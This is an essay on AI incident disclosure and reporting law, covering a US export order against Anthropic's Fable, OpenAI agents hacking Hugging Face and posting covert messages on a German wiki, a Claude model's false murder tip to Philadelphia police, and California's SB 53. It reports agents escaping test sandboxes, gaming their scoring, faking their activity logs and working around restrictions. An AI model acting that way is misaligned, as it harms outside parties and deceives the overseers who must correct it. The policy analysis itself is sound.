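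There is still a good case for acting first and explaining later. Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people, and Anthropic says the underlying model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Public consultation would have taken weeks, and publishing a description of the bypass would have shown attackers how to use it. A shutdown is also much easier to reverse than a successful attack on a hospital. An official who does not yet know how serious a flaw is may reasonably choose to inconvenience customers for a few weeks rather than risk such an attack.

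That argument justifies withholding the method, and perhaps the name of whoever reported it. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the legal basis, the conditions for restoring access or the likelihood that other developers would face similar orders. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that Commerce could have issued public guidance on the nature of the threat, the steps needed to remove it and whether other models might have the same weakness. That would have nearly passed Gutmann and Thompson's test, since only the details would have stayed secret. The four House members were willing to hear the evidence in a classified meeting. Secrecy also became less necessary once Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

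Even if officials had wanted to describe the danger, they had no agreed way to do it. Anthropic complained that neither companies nor governments had a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would need, and how easily others could learn the technique. A regulator could publish these scores without describing the jailbreak.

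### Who could contest the order

Anthropic was in the best position to object. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models, and the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe ones. But it wanted a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said this order was none of these. It still obeyed and sent technical staff to Washington, where they negotiated with the department that had issued the order. In Bovens's terms, Lutnick was both the actor under scrutiny and the forum that judged his conduct.

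These talks are the best-supported explanation for the outcome. In his second letter, Lutnick credited Anthropic's engagement with "significant progress". He later said, in a statement quoted in AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. AEI, a think tank, called this strong-arming. Anthropic may not have persuaded anyone that the original finding was harmless. It built a filter against a technique it considered routine defensive work, and the filter blocks more innocent programming requests than before.

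Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, was a paying customer whose Canadian developers, working from Canada, lost access to Fable. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal court on June 23 to set the order aside. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority and that a company could never recover what it lost during a suspension. Anthropic did not join the case. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, and Legion then dropped the suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The talks with Anthropic had begun well before the lawsuit, and nothing in the public record suggests that the suit sped them up. Whether remote access is an export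 remained unresolved, so the department could make the same argument again.

Foreign governments had even less leverage. The order cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models. The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too much on American providers. French and British politicians called for AI that no foreign government could switch off. None of them had a formal way to appeal. The first easing of the controls offers little sign that their complaints worked, since it restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations but not to allied institutions.

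Members of the public could complain, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The four House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, covering his evidence, the outside evaluators involved and the criteria for restoring access, and asked for a reply by June 26. He eased the restrictions that day, but there is no evidence that the deadline was the reason. Congress got Kessler to answer some questions in public two weeks after the controls had ended.

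### What the public release changed

Outsiders learned of Mythos Preview only after weeks of internal use, whereas the government intervened three days after Fable went on sale. Officials already knew about Fable from pre-launch tests, but the release let many more people test the finished product. One of the companies that found a weakness had a chief executive who could report it directly to the administration.

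The release also made the government's order hard to hide. "Is informed" letters are normally private, but so many people were using Fable that its disappearance needed an explanation, and Anthropic gave one the same day. If the letter had concerned a model used only inside the company, some foreign employees would have lost access, and outsiders might never have heard of the model or the order. That would have been what Gutmann and Thompson call a deep secret, kept jointly by the company and the government.

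Even a public model can face restrictions that are hard to contest. In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers left out of that group had no formal order to challenge. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared that Fable's treatment would instead make AI companies less open with the government about their models.

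## The Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents: how outsiders found out

During internal testing in July 2026, OpenAI agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share open-source models and datasets. Agents are AI models that use software tools to work through long tasks by themselves, and some of these ran on an unreleased model. OpenAI had not intended the intrusion, so outsiders had no release decision to contest, unlike with Mythos and Fable. They depended on OpenAI to decide whom to tell and when. The company had seen signs of trouble in May, but the public did not learn that until August.

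### From the first signs to OpenAI's statement

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dated the earliest relevant activity to May 8. By late May, one of its teams had noticed agents behaving in ways the company had not authorised. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Another alert, on July 5, led security staff to a serious compromise inside OpenAI's own network. They made repairs, and testing resumed two days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling that alert did not recognise the significance of what the other team had seen in May.

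The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, then announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face had counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After a new alert on July 19, OpenAI investigated further, compared evidence with Hugging Face on July 20 and realised the two companies were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

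How quickly OpenAI disclosed the intrusion depends on where one starts counting. It went public one day after linking its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face, which is very fast. But that was 16 days after the alert of July 5, 24 days after the alert of June 27 and about eight weeks after the internal team's observations. The intrusion had not yet happened in May, so OpenAI could not have announced it then, but it could have looked harder at what its agents were doing. It later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

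Any rule with a reporting deadline that runs from when a company "knows" about an incident therefore has to specify whose knowledge counts. If only the executives' knowledge counts, a company where warnings are slow to reach them gets more time to report.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI would have spoken so soon if Hugging Face had kept quiet. By July 20, Hugging Face's investigators had found a trace of OpenAI's systems in their own records, so OpenAI could not count on staying anonymous. But OpenAI was evidently willing to publish some bad news before anyone else did. KQED reports that the day before its statement, OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which an unreleased model got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

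### How the public account grew

OpenAI (2026) called its first statement preliminary. The statement named GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and "an even more capable pre-release model", but did not mention the alerts of June 27 and July 5. Executives at other AI companies wanted more information, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a round table on July 23. The next day, a spokesperson promised a technical report but gave no date for it, according to Fortune (2026).

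On July 28, OpenAI clarified that it had not been preparing to release the second model, which it now described as a research prototype for internal use only. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the intrusion into Hugging Face, and a few more accounts during other tests. Hugging Face published its own 23-page report alongside the update (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI, which ran the agents, contributed to that report but did not publish its own detailed account until four weeks later.

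In early August, OpenAI disclosed in a talk at Black Hat, a computer security conference, that unauthorised communication between agents had begun in May and that the compromise of its own network had continued after July 13. The full technical report followed on August 26, 36 days after the first statement. News outlets then covered the June 27 alert, for example in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

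OpenAI had good reasons to publish in stages. Its investigators were still reconstructing what had happened, and some of the flaws the agents had found were in other companies' software and needed to be repaired first. But those reasons apply less to the dates of earlier alerts, which are no use to an attacker and matter a great deal in judging whether OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI could have said in July that it had received the alerts, even if it needed more time to establish that they were connected.

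Because of the delay, members of a California legislative committee had to question state officials about the incident without OpenAI's full account of what happened and when. They held their hearing on August 10, sixteen days before the technical report came out.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also let in three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of unpaid work at OpenAI's offices. They analysed about 1,300 records of agents at work and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

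Their report, which came out on the same day as OpenAI's, gave the public new details about the attack's scale and motive. Roughly 700 agents had joined the attack, whereas people had previously believed that one or two were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had written in July that the models were after the solutions to their test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

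OpenAI set the period under investigation, the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. It began a month after the internal team noticed something wrong and ended three days before Hugging Face's announcement. Nearly all the data the investigators reviewed came from the last week. They had agreed to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

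By agreement, the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the quality of the company's own investigation or its plans for repair. The alerts of June 27 and July 5 fell within the 18 days, but the agreed questions did not cover the decision to let the test continue. They also did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

The public therefore has independent evidence about the agents' conduct, but relies mostly on OpenAI's own account of its employees' conduct. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that there was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". Wijk and colleagues explained the limits of their investigation at length, but newspaper summaries have little room for them, so a reader who hears only that independent experts investigated may assume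 that they examined the company too.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. As a safeguard, the investigators negotiated a statement at the top of their report on whether the redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that nothing important was missing except where marked. One marked gap concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the unreleased model, which the investigators could not run themselves. There was also so much material that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Since Sol had taken part in the intrusion, they could not rule out that it had misled them.

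OpenAI could have refused to let the investigators in at all. Instead it extended the original two days and twice invited them back to examine more data, and they thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent". A narrow brief also made some sense, because three people could not have investigated a whole company in six days. But a shortage of time is a reason to give investigators more of it, and does not explain why the company's response should be off limits.

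The Decoder reported that, after OpenAI's first statement, METR wanted AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, including how training and deployment had produced the behaviour. Ideally, METR wanted independent researchers to do this work, or at least review it. The investigation that followed covered the agents' reasoning but not how training had produced it. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI had chosen which questions the forum could ask, and the forum had no power to impose consequences.

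### The German website

Nine days after the two reports came out, Reuters revealed another incident. Beginning in May, OpenAI agents had posted thousands of messages to one another on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). Researchers led by an AI safety nonprofit, the Nightingale Collective, had found the messages in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity. They counted roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had taken about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

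More than three months had passed since the activity began. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Four people said that efforts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation. It added that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. On September 5, a day after the Reuters story, the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behaviour, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

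OpenAI's point about relevance is correct as far as it goes, but it shows that what a company discloses depends heavily on how it defines an incident. The outside investigators could not have supplied the missing information, because the German activity began before their 18-day period and they had agreed not to look for a wider pattern.

On September 9, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that six individuals or groups had found traces of the agents on more than ten other websites. One researcher counted 18 sites and Nightingale counted 23, but Sydney Von Arx, who runs Nightingale, said, "We have no idea how much is out there." The sites included a chemistry wiki set up by a Massachusetts schoolteacher and the personal pages of two Polish technology workers.

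The difference in publicity may reflect what the victims were able to do. Hugging Face had a security team that could detect an intrusion, investigate it and publish the results, while a nearly dormant wiki had a volunteer who deleted the strange pages. The difference may also reflect how serious the harm was. Satter and Seetharaman described the behaviour on the other sites as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam. One security researcher considered the agents' tampering with DseWiki a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed.

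An incident that does little damage, such as spam, can still be important evidence. Nolan (2026) noted in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that events on the wiki closely paralleled those that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Anyone trying to judge in July whether that intrusion was a freak accident would have wanted to know about the wiki. A disclosure threshold based only on damage would not have covered the wiki incident.

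### The political response

Some observers praised OpenAI's first statement for its frankness, but David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, said, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it," in remarks collected by Common Dreams. Peter Wildeford argued that the government needed to see what companies were building, because it could not rely on tests before release or on companies volunteering useful information.

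The intrusion was the kind of focusing event that Birkland described, and advocates had a policy ready. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required annual outside audits of the leading AI companies' safety practices. Wiener told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the incident. He was defending his own bill, but the audits could at least have given outsiders access without an invitation from OpenAI.

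At the August 10 hearing, an official from the state's emergency services office testified that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in 2025. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The governor's office replied to critics that he had signed SB 53 and that its authors had designed it to be updated.

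Other officials sought OpenAI's records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, and state investigators do not have to limit themselves to questions the company chooses. Members of Congress demanded key documents, but Mission Local reported in September that they had received little in response. Members of the European Parliament responded to the German incident by urging the EU's AI Office to act instead of letting companies regulate themselves, according to Euronews (2026).

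In early September, Wiener and two other lawmakers who wrote state AI laws, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked the leading AI developers to jointly negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, which third parties would verify. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they proposed it because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and that they did not see it as a replacement for legislation. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies also signed a letter calling for slower development. Employees can put pressure on a company that the public cannot, since they may know about unreleased models and the company depends on their work.

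It is unclear whether the disclosures changed public opinion, because no known poll used the same question before and after them. The responses of officials and employees are better documented than the wider public's.

### What changed, and what did not

The incidents changed company practice faster than they changed the law. When Mission Local reviewed the response in early September, California's reporting rules had not changed and the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law. By then, OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, were calling for a stronger SB 53.

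On September 16, twelve days after the Reuters story about the wiki, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. OpenAI released it with six reports on cases from the previous six months. The company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). That process could be as important as the publications, because one team's observations in May had meant so little to the leaders handling the alert in July. But the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can revise it, and no regulator has to check which cases the company leaves out.

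OpenAI also locked away the research model, delayed some training, and promised tighter isolation of its tests, closer monitoring and a more centralised response to incidents. Outsiders can read these promises, but the investigators from METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess them.

Other companies began to look for similar problems and publish what they found. In July, KQED could name only OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping its test environment, but noted that the others' silence did not prove they had nothing to report. By September, Meta had also disclosed incidents. Anthropic had searched 481 million records of past model activity and found four models that had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The company blamed a faulty set-up in which the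 models were told they were in a simulation but were connected to the internet. It said it had notified everyone affected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new tool that blocks attempted escapes in real time and alerts a person.

These searches are probably the most useful result of the July disclosure, since Anthropic found unreported incidents, which show how much outsiders had been missing.

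Incident reports could become even more important if companies keep their newest models internal or release them more slowly, because outsiders would have fewer chances to test those models themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that unreleased models were behind some of the most serious incidents, and that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

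### Anthropic's October report and the false murder tip

On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions its Claude models took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

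The case that drew most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller released models. Anthropic had been testing a model by having it interact with randomly selected websites, according to KYW Newsradio's *PPD receives false unsolved homicide report from Anthropic AI model* (2026). One was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. On July 18 the model submitted a made-up tip. Anthropic and the police both confirmed this, according to Lund's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

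The police site flagged the tip as spam, according to *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* (O'Mara, 2026). The police still called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting the submission and telling them "unacceptable" (*Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case*, PhillyVoice, 2026). The public learned of the tip on October 9, 83 days after the model sent it.

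Part of that delay arose because Anthropic first had to discover what its model had done, whereas OpenAI officials reportedly knew about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet. A legal deadline that runs from discovery would shorten delays like OpenAI's, but not the time a developer takes to discover an incident. To shorten that time, a developer has to monitor its tests well enough to notice a false police report when the model submits it. Searching for escapes might not be enough, because Anthropic had deliberately given the model access to live websites in this test.

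### What an affected third party is owed

The public needed an accurate account of what had gone wrong across many tests and could reasonably wait while Anthropic checked it, but the police needed to know straight away that one particular message was false. A detective who took the message seriously might have wasted days or suspected an innocent person, and a short private email could have prevented that.

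The computer industry already has such a custom for software flaws. OpenAI followed it on July 6, when it told a software company about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited, one day after OpenAI's responders had investigated the damage. It also contacted Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to the intrusion. But Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters in September that OpenAI had not been in touch. DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. The researchers also saw signs that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site after the episode. If the researchers are right, it is harder to argue that the company could not find the people affected.

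California requires companies to reveal that hackers have breached their data, as KQED noted, but a developer whose own agents did the hacking had no equivalent duty of public disclosure. The California rule is a partial model for a duty to notify third parties, which could apply whenever an agent, without permission, uses someone's account, changes their site or gives them false information. Notice could be required before a full investigation or a finding of serious harm. It would need to identify the developer, the date and the accounts, pages or messages involved, so that the recipient could check their records and undo the damage. It should also name a person who has to reply.

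Developers could object that agents touch thousands of websites and that warning every owner about every trivial edit would bury the serious cases. Limiting the duty to unauthorised changes would deal with much of this problem. Some owners are also hard to reach. Reuters contacted owners of the obscure sites, and none replied. To help such owners, a developer could publish samples of the text its agents left behind, so that owners could search for it themselves. Outside investigators found many of the sites in a similar way, by matching text from the German wiki with text elsewhere.

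Telling people about an incident does not by itself repair the damage. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its restricted cybersecurity programme and helped with the investigation, but there is no public sign that it offered anything to the volunteer who cleaned up the wiki. Someone in that position may have a claim for the cost, but cannot pursue it without knowing whose agents were responsible. Leitner held "the people and organizations behind" the AI responsible.

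An affected party may also want privacy, which can conflict with the public's interest in the incident. In its technical report, OpenAI named Modal, a cloud company, and quoted Modal's confirmation that the agents had not compromised its platform. The report called another affected service only "Organization 1". Withholding the name is a reasonable compromise if the organisation asked for it, since the public can still learn what the agents did. But the developer should not be able to cite the victim's privacy to keep the whole incident secret.

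## California's SB 53: what must be reported, and what falls below the threshold

California already had a law on reporting AI incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but a state official concluded that the intrusion fell below the law's reporting threshold. Governor Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It was the first of its kind in the United States, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

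### Who the law covers

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later rounds of training count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer, so the law can apply to a company before it has finished or sold a model.

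The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Legislators added a revenue test, then set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening startups, according to a 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis.

Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. This definition is narrower than the one most writers on AI use. It excludes internal use, although some separate duties apply to that. It is unclear how the definition applies to a programme like Anthropic's early sharing of Mythos, in which partners were both trying out the model and using it to find flaws.

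### What the public gets and what the state keeps

The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the confidential reports.

| Document | When it is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | Always online, with a yearly review | Anyone |
| Transparency report on a new model | Before or at release | Anyone |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Cal OES |
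| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES |
| Warning that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours of discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| Cal OES's annual report on incidents, anonymised and aggregated | From January 1, 2027 | Legislature and governor |

Each large developer must write its own safety framework explaining how it defines dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights, and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The state does not approve the framework, but a developer violates the law if it does not follow what it published. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

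A transparency report gives basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as security permits. Gutmann and Thompson asked governments to be similarly open about what they keep secret.

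Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. The legislature said it exempted them because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law does not list internal-use summaries among the reports they may pass on, and Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

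A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the law sets no fine for those that don't.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both cut the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours but keep essentially the same definition of an incident, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*. Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act with amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that, unlike California's law, New York's still exempts universities engaged in research and covers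 only models developed or operated at least partly in the state.

### The four categories, applied to Hugging Face

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied all four to the intrusion in July, soon after OpenAI's first statement.

If someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, the developer has to report it only if death or bodily injury results. This category does not cover the intrusion, because it injured nobody. It also would not cover a foreign government copying the weights of the world's most capable model if nobody was physically hurt.

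Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The law defines such a risk as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. What OpenAI's agents did plausibly fits both of these descriptions, but the damage was far below the required scale.

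A developer must also report losing control of a frontier model if this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but again nobody was injured.

The remaining category, deception, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It does not require harm, but the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

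Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had been deceptive. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, but they might simply have been using every means available. Nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had hidden what they were doing. According to Mission Local, the independent investigation in August found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes deception much easier to establish than it was in July.

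The requirement about evaluations is arguably met too. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' hacking skills, but as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test encourages models to get around controls, but that reply is weak if the controls were meant to keep the models inside the test.

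Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest part to prove. Arnold and Llerena accept that autonomous hacking makes a model's actions potentially more serious, but so do most improvements in capability. The intrusion caused limited financial harm and nothing close to mass injury. But hundreds of agents attacked a company without human direction, and that is evidence about the kind of conduct the law lists. SB 53 does not specify how large an increase in risk is "material", or what to compare it with, so both readings are defensible. Arnold and Llerena concluded that it was far from clear whether the law covered the intrusion.

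The state was firmer. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators in August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold." A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. That limit is sensible for ordinary incidents, such as an employee opening a fraudulent email, but less persuasive for an attack that a company's own models carried out. Much of the public evidence of deception came out after Snow gave the state's answer, though he may have learned of it privately before then.

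As of late November, later incidents had not clearly met the legal definition either, according to Fischer and Presta. They describe an OpenAI agent that breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, then sent an email to a general public inbox. In another incident, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

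### A threshold that asks for proof too early

The deception category is circular. Judging whether an incident demonstrates increased catastrophic risk requires examining the model's logs, its instructions, and the strength of the controls it defeated. The developer holds that evidence, and the state would normally get it through a report, but the developer has to report only if the evidence already shows the increased risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reporting is meant to produce this information, so a law should not require it "before a report is ever sent".

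The developer is also the first to decide whether its own incident must be reported. If it decides no report is required, it sends nothing, and the state has no document it can use to check that decision. The Hugging Face attack was an exception because the victim was able to detect and announce it.

Lowering the threshold would achieve little unless companies also had to report more detail. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI's first public statement gave more detail than that. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to ask how hard the test environment was to escape, how long detection took, and whether the company had seen similar incidents before. If OpenAI had answered that last question honestly in July, it might have disclosed what its staff had noticed in May.

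One proposal is to require only a simple notice at first for a wide range of events, with a fuller report once the company has dealt with the emergency or when officials ask for it. The company could then concentrate on stopping an attack, and the state would know that something had happened and could ask about it. Regulators would need powers to investigate and to adjust the rules.

### How the definition became so narrow

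Politics explains much of SB 53's caution. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required companies to undergo annual outside audits, determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, and keep a way to shut those models down. Mission Local reports that eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom before the veto, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical".

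After the veto, Newsom convened experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed the principle "trust but verify". SB 53, which focuses on transparency, followed the same year. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that safety and liability provisions had been traded away. At one stage, the bill would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident, but the final law does not.

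SB 1047's supporters say it would have made a difference in 2026, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have advanced state policy by about two years. The audits would have been annual, so one completed in the spring could have missed agents that began misbehaving in May. But auditors would have had a legal right to enter the company and a reason to ask how warnings reached its leaders, which is the stronger argument for the bill.

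The definition matters beyond California because other states have copied it, and a gap in California's law can spread along with its better features. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks in the California, New York and Illinois laws and in bills elsewhere.

### What different thresholds catch and miss

A developer can estimate before training begins whether a model will cross a threshold based on computing power. The threshold applies even if the company never releases the model, and it doesn't require agreement on how dangerous the model is. But computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. Critics of SB 1047 warned that a fixed figure could come to cover routine development while missing smaller, efficiently trained models with worrying abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Smaller models can also cause incidents, as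 Claude Haiku 4.5 did with its false murder tip. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about models below its threshold. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition that sets the threshold, but the legislature would have to make the change.

Revenue shows which companies can afford lawyers and safety staff, but it is a poor measure of what their models can do. A well-funded laboratory could train a very powerful model, use it only for its own research and sell almost nothing. Under SB 53 it would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to write a safety framework or send summaries of internal-use risk. The revenue test therefore removes these two requirements for the kind of developer whose work outsiders are least able to see.

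A threshold based on capability is closer to what people care about. A rule might apply once a model can find and exploit serious software flaws without help, which would have covered Mythos before anyone misused it. But someone has to test for the capability, and a model may perform worse in tests than in use. SB 53 leaves each large developer to define its own capability thresholds, so two companies can treat equally dangerous models differently.

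Harm is easier to establish after the fact, and a threshold of 50 deaths would produce few trivial reports. But the government would learn little from them, since officials would normally hear about a disaster on that scale anyway. The threshold also excludes near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts as incidents and defines as events that could have caused real-world harm but did not. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

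Arnold and Llerena prefer a test based on what would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. It would cover unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as hacking and biology, and failures of safety or security. The threshold would in effect be how surprising an event is, and both the Hugging Face intrusion and the agents' messages on the German wiki would have met it.

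Using surprise as the test for reporting also has weaknesses. The developer knows best what it expected, and it could avoid a report by saying that its staff had foreseen the behaviour. A gradual change, such as AI taking over more of a company's research each month, might never surprise anyone enough to trigger a report. Arnold and Llerena expect the list of reportable events to change as regulators learn, so they want an agency to be able to revise it. Published examples would also help, because if the rules listed "an agent gained access to an outside system without permission" as reportable, a developer could not avoid reporting it by claiming to have expected it.

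A reporting law needs different thresholds for different decisions. Computing power is a reasonable way to decide which developers the law covers, but a list of surprising or unauthorised events is a better way to decide what they must report. Proven harm could then determine how quickly they must act and how much they must investigate. SB 53 relies mostly on harm to decide what must be reported, so it misses events that are most useful to learn about early.

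### When the duty should begin

SB 53 requires companies to publish a report when they release a model, report incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and submit summaries of internal-use risk on a regular schedule. Staff starting to use a new model does not itself trigger a report.

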